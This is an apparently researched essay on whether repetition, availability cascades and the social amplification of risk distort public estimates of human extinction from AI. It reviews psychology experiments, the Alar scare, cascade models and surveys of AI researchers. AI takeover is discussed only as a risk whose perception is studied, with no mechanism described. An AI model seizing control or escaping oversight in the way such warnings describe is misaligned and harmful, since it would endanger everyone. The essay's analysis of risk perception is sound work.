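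The three-to-one ratio includes videos that are no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, such as one of dancing AI-generated pandas, so it doesn't compare good news with bad. Someone who watches a hundred panda videos and one interview about extinction has still heard only one side of the argument. The ratio may also depend on how the researchers found the videos, since they searched for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI. *Memes > Doom* gives shares of total views rather than views per video, so it can't show whether a frightening video attracts more viewers than a cheerful one.

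Extinction videos often repeat what a few prominent people have said, so ten of them may contain only one person's judgment. Many of the most popular ones just showed Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, or summarized the opinions of other well-known figures.

In September 2026, Coxon's resignation message drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). All the existential-risk videos in the Free Systems sample together had about 40 million, if their share was 2%. A view on X is not the same as a video play, but the gap shows how much a count of articles or videos can miss, because one viral post counts as a single item even though it can reach more people than thousands of others.

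Many of those people were learning something that AI researchers had discussed for years. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hinton had already estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause extinction, and Axios had reported a year earlier that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". People who knew those figures had little reason to change their estimate because of Hubinger's, but people who had never heard them could reasonably become more worried on learning that several leading experts took the danger seriously.

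## Can repetition alone make a risk seem larger?

Repetition makes claims more believable, even though hearing the same warning again should not change anyone's estimate of a risk. In experiments that the psychologist Lynn Hasher and colleagues published in 1977, students rated trivia statements, including false ones, as truer when they had seen them in an earlier session. But most people have no strong feelings about trivia, so research on memory and on how people copy one another gives a better idea of whether repeated warnings could inflate estimates of a danger as serious as human extinction.

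### The availability heuristic

When people don't know how common something is, they often judge by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. It is easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter, such as "make".

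Judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. But Tversky and Kahneman point out that repetition also strengthens associations in memory, and people then use the strength of an association to judge frequency. Someone who keeps hearing "AI" and "extinction" together may come to think extinction is more likely without learning anything new.

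*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) applied the idea to danger by asking 74 people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants thought floods killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about nine times as many. They also gave similar figures for accidents and disease, although disease killed 15 times as many. The researchers suspected that news coverage partly caused these errors. A local newspaper had reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common.

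In another experiment, they warned new participants about the effects of publicity and vivid memories and asked them to correct for these, but the warning didn't help. So a reader who knows that AI coverage is lopsided may still find it hard to adjust for the imbalance.

Participants also overestimated rare causes of death in general. Measles killed about five Americans a year and never appeared as a cause of death in the newspaper sample, but the typical estimate in one group was 331. So if people overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, press coverage may not be the reason.

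The link between media coverage and risk estimates has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed the Oregon data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media overrepresented dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and homicide. But only the Oregon participants overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones, and the combined data favored no difference between the two by about seven to one. Deaths among people's acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur infers that people can discount examples they know only from the media.

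This undermines a common argument about AI, that the press exaggerates dramatic dangers, so its readers must too. But the studies were small, and like the Swedish experiment on school news, they covered a subject people know from their own lives. Friends and relatives can only offer opinions about an AI takeover, and many of those opinions are secondhand.

### How a belief can feed on itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combined the availability heuristic with a theory of how people influence one another. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible because people repeat it more often in public.

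Part of the process is an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a subject treat other people's stated beliefs as evidence. Suppose Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but assumes Ames has a reason. Cotton would otherwise have dismissed the idea, but accepts it because two people already seem to believe it. By the time Douglas hears about the dump, three people are worried, and she joins them without looking into it.

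People also conform to protect their reputations, and Kuran and Sunstein call the result a reputational cascade. If Cotton still thinks the dump is harmless, he may say he is worried so that nobody calls him callous. Douglas can't tell that he is pretending, so she sincerely believes the dump is dangerous. As some doubters fall silent, the others find fewer people who agree with them and begin to wonder whether they have missed something.

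Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and count activists, companies, journalists and officials among them. Most of them probably believe their own warnings, at least roughly. They don't always need to recruit others, because hearing one person repeat a claim can have much the same effect as hearing a second person endorse it.

A cascade requires people to react to one another, so a sudden wave of fear is not necessarily a cascade. Millions of people can come to fear flying without a cascade if they see the same plane crash on television and each decides independently that flying is dangerous.

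### The Alar scare

Kuran and Sunstein's clearest example of deliberate repetition concerns Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep the fruit on the tree longer. About 1% of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study of rats and mice. Moderate amounts of Alar had not given the animals more tumors, but high doses of UDMH had. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from these early results that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 of the preschool children exposed to it.

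The television program *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Newspapers and talk shows repeated it, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a group to campaign against pesticides. The council wanted the story to take on "a life of its own" and had planned for its message to reach ordinary consumers from so many outlets that they couldn't avoid it.

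Stores and school cafeterias got rid of their apples. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand had fallen sharply. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Researchers call this kind of secondary damage a ripple effect. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the year ended.

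Later evidence suggests that the fear was excessive. The EPA lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the council's figure, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Some scientists disagreed, including David Rall and Philip Landrigan, who defended the science behind the campaign in *The Washington Post* in 1998. But the council's figure was 26 times even the EPA's first, higher estimate.

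Repetition clearly helped the false number reach people, but it is less clear that they believed it because others did. A parent who threw out the apples after watching *60 Minutes* was trusting a respected program, and might have done the same if nobody else had been watching. Copying better explains why one school after another banned apples. Reputational pressure may explain why the EPA announced that it would seek changes in the law to make suspected carcinogens easier to ban, even though its own estimate was far below the council's.

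### How a rational crowd goes wrong

Copying can mislead a crowd even if everyone in it is honest, rational and indifferent to reputation. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) proved this with a simple model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the model, people take turns deciding which of two equally likely answers is right. Each person receives a private signal and sees what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices.

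Suppose the question is whether a new technology is dangerous, each signal is right 60% of the time, and the technology is in fact safe. The first person follows their own signal, so they say "safe" with a probability of 60%. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, they say the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and they flip a coin. The probabilities after two people are therefore:

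$$P(\text{both say safe}) = 0.6 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.48$$

$$P(\text{both say dangerous}) = 0.4 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.28$$

The remaining 24% of the time, they disagree.

If the first two agree, the third person goes along with them, whatever their own signal. Two matching choices have a likelihood ratio of 0.48/0.28, or about 1.7, while a single signal has a ratio of only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their signal. The fourth person has no more to go on than the third did and copies too, as does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is:

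$$\frac{0.28}{0.48 + 0.28} \approx 0.37$$

A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, and a crowd of a million does barely better. If 101 people revealed their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The crowd has more than enough information to get the answer right, but nearly all of it stays private.

In this model, someone who meets a million people who all say "dangerous" should be only 63% sure that the crowd is right, the same as after meeting the first two. The crowd's opinion is also fragile, because a newcomer whose signals are right 70% of the time has better evidence than the whole crowd has revealed and should follow their own signal.

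The model isn't biased toward alarm. If the technology is dangerous, the crowd still settles on "safe" 37% of the time. It can even settle on "safe" whatever signals people receive. If people start out thinking there is a 30% chance of danger, an alarming signal raises this to only 39%, so the first person says "safe" regardless of their signal, and so does everyone else. Even if most people received an alarming signal, nobody would find out that they had.

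Learning from others can also pool information efficiently, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Whether it does depends largely on whether people share their reasons or only their conclusions. AI researchers publish arguments and probabilities that others can check, so the cascade model fits them poorly. It better fits someone who sees only a series of headlines, each about another worried expert.

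### AI warnings since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, hundreds of other researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The center said that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted the number of experts who shared that concern to be common knowledge.

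That makes the center an unusually open availability entrepreneur. But it may have freed people to say what they already thought rather than pressured them to feign alarm. Kuran and Sunstein recognize both possibilities.

Anonymous surveys help tell these apart, because nobody's reputation depends on the answers. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in the fall of 2023, a few months after the statement. Both times, the median probability they gave for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Their concern therefore predates the 2023 letters, which don't seem to have increased it much. The test is crude, since people like round numbers and a median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change.

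Copying is easier to find outside the field. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech. This was not unreasonable, since politicians have to rely on experts on such risks. But anyone who counted her as another independent voice would be counting the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

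Open letters can create this problem too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed, but they had also signed the 2023 statement, so their names added little new evidence. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry also signed, and they move in such different circles that a wish to please the same people can hardly explain both signatures. But neither is an expert on AI, so their support is better evidence that the worry has spread than that it is correct.

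Social pressure can also make people hide their fears. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jokes like that make people embarrassed to admit concern. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a woman who is privately alarmed about pollution but acts unconcerned, because a newspaper columnist who could damage her career has dismissed the danger. An Nvidia employee who feared extinction would have a similar reason to keep quiet after hearing Huang call such talk nonsense.

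It is hard to say which pressure is stronger, because people who hide their opinions leave no public record and the balance probably varies from place to place. A researcher might exaggerate the danger among colleagues on a safety team and play it down at a company that sells chips. Kuran and Sunstein expect such differences, since cascades can stay within a small community whose members mostly listen to one another.

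### Do AI companies promote fear of extinction?

Some critics think AI companies are the most important availability entrepreneurs. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, but Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. Warning of catastrophe also lets AI companies claim that only they can control what they have built.

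The main evidence is the sequence of events in 2023. In March, while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them followed it. In September, moments after repeating the extinction warning, von der Leyen praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

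This behavior could be a cynical strategy, but executives might also act this way if they sincerely feared the technology and didn't want to stop while their rivals continued. The case against the tobacco companies includes a meeting of executives in December 1953. Kayser-Bril has no comparable evidence about AI companies, and thinks they probably noticed how well the message worked rather than agreeing on it in secret.

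Kayser-Bril also argues that governments used to worry only about proven harms, and that official documents on AI from before 2023 did not list societal collapse as a risk. This is not quite right, because the White House's 2016 report on the future of AI described a scenario in which superintelligent machines left humans extinct. The report concluded, however, that such fears should have little effect on policy at the time.

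The best reply is that many people who give these warnings have no AI product to promote. Hinton left Google shortly before signing the 2023 statement so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. The researchers in the 2022 survey answered anonymously. Companies also have reasons to keep the public calm, as Axios noted about Huang.

OpenAI's behavior in 2024 doesn't fully fit the charge either. The company opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harms from AI, which it might have welcomed if it wanted lawmakers to focus on catastrophe instead of present harms. Kayser-Bril could answer that companies want talk of catastrophe and voluntary rules, but never binding ones. That would explain OpenAI's opposition to the bill, but not Hinton's case.

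If the charge is correct and a chief executive would have signed the extinction statement whether or not the danger was real, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither raise nor lower a forecaster's estimate. Kuran and Sunstein observe that some people assume the opposite of whatever a corporation claims, and readers who distrust AI companies could easily make that mistake here.

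### Who gets accused of a cascade?

People rarely describe a fear they share as an availability cascade. Kuran and Sunstein's three main cases are all scares they consider exaggerated: Alar, the chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and the suspicion of terrorism after a 1996 plane crash. They tell readers who disagree about a particular case that their argument doesn't depend on it, since they could have used many others. They also readily admit to using vivid stories to exploit the availability heuristic. Twelve years later, *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) used Love Canal and Alar again in discussing how governments neglect probabilities.

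The theory is more balanced than its best-known examples suggest. Kuran and Sunstein also see cascades in the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. They say cascades can end a harmful silence, but can also make people ignore dangers that later kill many of them.

The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the most prominent AI optimists, considers the theory the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. In *Availability Cascades*, he warns that neither the existence nor the size of a cascade shows how important its topic is. He also describes startup founders as availability entrepreneurs whose job is to start cascades about their products. By that standard, enthusiasm for AI is as likely to be a cascade as fear of it.

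Whether fear of AI is a cascade therefore reveals little about the size of the risk, because people would copy one another and worry about their reputations even if the danger were real. To show that a cascade has inflated people's estimates, a critic has to know roughly what they would have believed without it. The EPA's calculations provided a benchmark for Alar, but there is none for AI extinction. The nearest substitute is what informed people believed before the warnings became popular. Researchers surveyed in 2022, before the letters, were about as worried as those surveyed afterward, although the 2022 group may have influenced one another in earlier years.

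## What makes a society play a risk up or down?

Availability cascades don't explain why some small dangers frighten a whole country while much larger ones bother hardly anyone, because people can copy one another's alarm about almost anything. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for studying this puzzle, in which amplification makes a danger seem larger than originally assessed and attenuation makes it seem smaller.

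### From an event to its ripples

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a scientific finding, which people treat as a signal of how dangerous something is. The strength of the signal depends partly on what the event seems to reveal. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm millions who take it as a sign that nobody fully controls the technology.

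Kasperson and colleagues listed several events that could send especially strong signals. One was regulators or company officials resigning for reasons of conscience, which leads people to conclude that managers are hiding the risks. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic closely fits that description. Another was a scientific dispute, which leads people to conclude that the experts don't understand the danger.

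The signals then pass through the framework's amplification stations, which include scientists, government agencies, the news media, activist groups and friends. Each station drops some of the information, interprets the rest and passes it on. Anyone who hears about a risk and tells someone else is also a station. Kasperson and colleagues expected alarm to depend on how much information people receive, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it brings to mind, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear power.

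People respond by avoiding a product, protesting or demanding new rules, and these responses have ripple effects, like the apple growers' losses in the Alar scare. When Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

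Ripples can also change the danger itself. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, but it devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation. Operators around the world began to shut down and restart their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor. A warning about AI could instead reduce the danger by leading governments to adopt rules that prevent a catastrophe. If no catastrophe then came, that wouldn't show that the warning had been exaggerated.

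### Hidden hazards

Attenuation involves the same steps. The 1988 paper's examples are smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon gas in houses, and aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that can contaminate peanut butter. These harm people one at a time and rarely produce a newsworthy event. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody could cope with worrying about every danger, but it can also keep people from protecting themselves.

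A single station can amplify one part of a risk and attenuate another. In 1984 the EPA was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that also entered the air from leaded gasoline. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and water because Americans were very worried about chemicals in them, although it knew that gasoline was a significant source of exposure. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not about the cancer risk from the air.

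Roger Kasperson and Jeanne Kasperson called neglected dangers hidden hazards, and in a 1991 essay they gave five reasons why such dangers stay hidden:

- Some build up slowly over large areas, so no single event draws attention to them.
- Some come from activities or beliefs that a society values too much to question.
- Some fall mainly on poor or isolated people.
- Some do much of their damage through ripples, which ordinary risk assessments leave out.
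- Some change institutions and ways of life faster than governments can respond.

*The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk*, a later paper by Kasperson and Kasperson (1996), examines how risks are played up and played down together, and argues that the way institutions handle a risk greatly shapes its effects.

The American opioid crisis is a more recent example. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective, describes a study of the crisis by Cantor and colleagues. Before 2011 the signs of danger grew stronger but the public response stayed muted, which allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency. After 2011 the media paid more attention and the public looked for someone to hold accountable. Cantor and colleagues also thought the framework gave too little weight to economic incentives, which matters to anyone who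 suspects that companies play down the risks of AI.

Reassurance can also spread more easily than alarm. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants in a network experiment could send their neighbors "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. Safe signals set off chains of messages more often than danger signals, whether or not a disaster was coming. When one was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. Participants may have learned from the earlier rounds, but nobody could learn that way from a catastrophe that happens only once.

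It is hard to tell whether societies exaggerate risks more often than they neglect them. The 2022 retrospective acknowledges that most research on the framework concerns amplification, although attenuation is just as common. Researchers can also study hidden hazards only after somebody notices them, so a count of known cases would probably understate attenuation.

### How messages change as people retell them

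Most of the framework's evidence came from case studies until Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested part of it in a laboratory in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. The topic was triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was disputed. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google results, then discussed triclosan with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person talked to a third, and so on. The experiment had 15 chains, most with about ten people.

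The facts disappeared quickly. In a typical chain, the first conversation included 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also diverged, with one focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to curves fitted to the data, the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many alarming statements as the first, but only 11% as many reassuring ones. People at the end of a chain therefore heard fewer alarming statements than people at the start, but also fewer reassuring statements for each alarming one.

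Speakers also adjusted the message to fit their own opinions. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to keep more of the negative statements and fewer of the positive ones. The correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers used opinions given after the conversations, so talking about triclosan may have influenced those opinions. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by asking 141 people how concerned they were before having them read the same articles and write a message about them. The correlation was about the same (0.29).

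Moussaïd and colleagues summarized the effect on listeners with a simple formula. Opinions run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and the message is scored by the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative:

$$\text{new opinion} = \text{old opinion} + 0.45 \times (\text{message} - \text{old opinion})$$

A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.58. That listener is then more likely to keep the bad news when retelling the message. In computer simulations, this loop usually drove the message to an extreme after 50 retellings, and the direction depended heavily on the group's initial beliefs. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could become very alarming or very reassuring through random changes.

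The triclosan chains moved towards alarm, but the participants were already fairly worried about chemicals, with an average score of 0.65. The same process could turn a warning about AI into reassurance if the people passing it on already thought the danger was silly.

The articles were also alarming to begin with. Popovic and colleagues found that 36% of the statements in them were negative and 9% positive, a ratio of four to one. In the control group's messages, 43% were negative and 13% positive, or about 3.3 to one. The first retelling left out a lot of neutral information, but it didn't increase the ratio of negative to positive statements.

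The other half of the participants had just been through a stressful mock job interview and arithmetic test. Their concern rose by 11 points out of 100 after they read the articles, compared with 23 in the control group, and their messages were less negative. This suggests that the same information can produce different amounts of alarm for reasons unrelated to the risk.

### Dread and balanced information

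Psychologists say people dread a risk when they see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Human extinction from AI fits that description. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread makes messages more negative by comparing nuclear energy with food additives, which people dread less. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains in which each person wrote a message for the next. The first person in each chain read documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements.

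Overall, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, while those about food additives did not. But when Jagiello and Hills compared the two trends directly, the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence for their conclusion that negativity grows faster when people dread the subject is weak. Participants' own risk ratings rose by about the same amount for both subjects.

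To find out whether balanced information could correct the drift, Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two at the sixth person. In one branch, that person read the original documents as well as the latest message. The documents made the new messages more accurate, with 20% of statements distorted compared with 61% in the other branch, but the messages were about as negative in both. With only seven chains for each subject, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in negativity.

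Even if the drift is real, it may not be a mistake, because the negative statements may have been more important than the positive ones. The documents on nuclear energy mentioned how much tax an average power plant pays, and also that about a third of the children examined in Fukushima had lumps or cysts on their thyroids. A reader who passes on the second fact and forgets the first may simply care more about children's health than about tax revenue. (A professor at the hospital that ran the tests doubted that radiation was the cause, and that kind of detail easily gets lost in a retelling.)

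Alarm can also fade without any correction. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on a burst of news about the dangers of genetically modified food. People saw more risk in the food while coverage was heavy and less once it declined, but their opinion of the food's benefits stayed low for at least a year. If AI follows the same pattern, the warnings of September 2026 could raise estimates of the risk briefly but reduce enthusiasm for the technology for longer.

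### Korean news and comments about AI

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, applied the framework to South Korea. They collected 56,468 articles about generative AI on Naver, the country's leading news portal, from between January 2023 and June 2024, along with 68,393 reader comments. They used a topic model, which groups passages with similar meanings. The largest news topics were about business, including companies' use of AI, chipmakers and the stock market. Kim and Jung describe the comments as dominated by negative themes such as gaming regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news.

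If they are right, the negativity came more from readers than from the press. That would fit the framework, in which everyone who receives a message can amplify it, and would count against the idea that people worry about AI only because of newspaper coverage. Kim and Jung likewise concluded that the media had limited influence on what commenters discussed.

The evidence for this is thin, because a topic model identifies what people write about, not what they think. Kim and Jung did not measure sentiment, so "negative" is their own reading of the themes. The largest group of comments was about short selling (betting that a share price will fall), and anger at short sellers is not fear of AI. A comment that compared ChatGPT to *The Terminator* and imagined machines keeping humans as servants ended up in the cryptocurrency group.

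The six largest topics also covered only about 12% of the news sentences and 26% of the comments that the model analyzed. Kim and Jung collected only the ten best-liked comments under each article, and these may be angrier or funnier than the rest.

They also measured how closely the text resembled descriptions of 22 risks from AI. The closest match for the news was cybersecurity. For the comments it was misuse, which scored 0.507, barely ahead of industry disruption at 0.506. Human extinction was not on the list, so the study can't show whether Koreans played that danger up or down. It also can't show whether any article changed a reader's estimate of a risk, because that would require measuring readers' beliefs before and after they saw the news.

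*Where Risk Travels* (Yao and Xi, 2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about risk. Respondents who noticed more false answers from AI also tended to see more media hype, and those who saw more hype perceived more risk. They were also more willing to share information about the risk, but no more likely to check whether that information was true. The survey can't show whether hype made people worry or worried people noticed more hype.

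Kim and Jung also cite more direct evidence about attention, a 2024 study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI. Videos that put more emphasis on threats to society drew more views and comments. This is evidence of an attention asymmetry, but the sample included only popular videos, so it can't show how well an ordinary frightening video does. A large audience also doesn't guarantee a change in beliefs. A European report, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread more widely on social media without amplifying the risk to the same degree.

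### Amplified compared with what?

The word "amplification" suggests that a risk has a correct size, which society then distorts. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip criticized the framework for this, and Rayner objected that it treats the experts' assessment as the correct one.

The 1988 paper tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. Technical assessments usually count deaths, injuries and damage but leave out effects such as lost trust in institutions, so a strong public reaction may bring the assessment closer to the full harm. But the paper also warns that attenuation can lead to "underestimation and underresponse", which assumes that a risk does have a true size.

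Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett suggested that researchers could get around the problem by studying how groups explain one another's reactions to a risk, without deciding which group is right. The 2022 retrospective presents this as a reply to Rayner and Rip. It is a sensible way to do sociology, but a forecaster can't use it to judge whether the public's estimate is too high.

Whether society has played AI risk up or down depends largely on the choice of baseline. Someone who agrees with Huang that talk of human extinction is nonsense will think society has amplified the risk, while someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% will think that a person who puts it at 2% has played it down.

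The chain experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can compare the message that enters a chain with the one that comes out, without assuming that the original was correct. They can measure how the message changed, but not whether the change was an error. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration banned triclosan from antibacterial soaps because manufacturers had not shown that it was safe for long-term daily use or worked better than plain soap. The participants who left the experiment more worried may have been right, though the ban doesn't prove that triclosan is dangerous.

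### Explaining either outcome

Critics also complain that the framework can explain anything after the fact. If Three Mile Island had caused little fear, a researcher could have credited reassuring officials and the lack of deaths. Several factors in the framework can indeed either raise or lower fear, including personal experience of a danger, according to the 1988 paper, and distrust of experts, according to the 2022 retrospective.

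Defenders reply that a framework doesn't have to make predictions to help researchers organize evidence and find hypotheses to test separately. Kasperson and colleagues accept in the retrospective that theirs is "not a predictive theory of social outcomes", which concedes much of the criticism. Cantor and colleagues similarly concluded in their opioid study that the framework helped them organize the history, but they could not use it to determine whether society had responded appropriately.

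*Social amplification of risk*, an early study of 128 hazard events, found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. Researchers who know those characteristics in advance could try to predict which dangers a society will exaggerate.

It would be hard to predict whether a society will play the risk of human extinction from AI up or down. The risk is new and frightening, and experts dispute it in public, all of which should amplify it. But it is also ambiguous and remote from daily life, and the retrospective lists ambiguity and psychological distance among the reasons people tend to play down systemic risks, which spread through interconnected systems.

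## What could make people underestimate AI risk?

Several pressures could make people underestimate AI risk, although most of the evidence for them concerns floods, pensions and company accounts rather than AI. Some lower the probability people assign to a catastrophe. Others make people less willing to act on that probability without changing it, which is a separate mistake.

### Disasters nobody remembers

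If people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, they should underestimate one that has no examples. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, suggested that this happens with human extinction. (Eliezer Yudkowsky later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he is hardly neutral.)

His best evidence is about floods. Research from 1962 found that people on flood plains had trouble imagining a flood unlike any they had experienced, and that managers treated the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Many people refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidized prices. Dams and levees can make matters worse by preventing small floods, because people then take fewer precautions and the rare large flood does so much damage that average yearly losses rise. If the same thing happens with AI, companies that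 fix their systems' minor faults could leave the public less prepared for a major one.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) extended the argument to politics. Voters do not demand protection from a disaster they can't recall, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people who might die. Legal penalties also do little to deter people from risking a catastrophe that could destroy the courts. Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern.

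Surveys on AI support this only weakly. The median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an AI outcome as bad as extinction, and the median American gave the same chance of extinction from all causes combined. That suggests the researchers are somewhat more worried about AI, but the two surveys asked different questions.

An AI takeover may also be easier to imagine than a record flood, because so many films have shown AI takeovers. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, six speakers blamed complacency, which they attributed partly to the absence of any past catastrophe. The study also recorded an opposing argument, that a century of robot fiction has taught people to see a takeover as the natural next step.

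Research on how people combine probabilities suggests that they may overestimate the risk of the kind of AI takeover they have seen in a film and still underestimate the total risk from all the ways AI could go wrong. At a forecasting conference, one group of analysts judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the chance of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave a higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The extra detail made the story more convincing. But people also underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%.

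Other people's calm can also lead someone to underestimate a risk. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, smoke seeped into a room where people were waiting. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. AI researchers may have influenced each other in the same way before 2023, but this explanation fits them less well now that hundreds of them have signed public warnings.

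### Nobody survives to record an extinction

Some researchers think humanity's clean record is also misleading because nobody would be here to notice if it were not clean. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate natural risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate catastrophes that leave no observers.

Their example is a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, with a 10% chance that humanity survives an eruption. If 100 planets faced those odds for one period, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive on only five of the other 50. Of the 55 planets still inhabited, five, or one in 11, would have an eruption on record. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

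In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. He points out that it shows what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the chance is 50%. Real geologists instead know the record and want to estimate the chance from it. They also know that their planet has lasted a long time, which would be very surprising if deadly eruptions were common.

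Suppose a planet's record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, both of which its people survived. The chance of an eruption could be one in two or one in 11. The probability of getting through a single period is 0.55 in the first case and 0.9182 in the second, so survival alone favors the lower figure by a large likelihood ratio:

$$\left(\frac{0.9182}{0.55}\right)^{22} \approx 79{,}000$$

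Among planets that survive, however, a record with two eruptions is about 15 times as probable if the chance is one in two as it is if the chance is one in 11. Ćirković and colleagues' argument relies on this second effect. The two effects together still favor one in 11 by about 5,200 to one. A coin that landed heads twice in 22 flips would give exactly the same ratio, so the geologists can use their record without adjusting it for survival.

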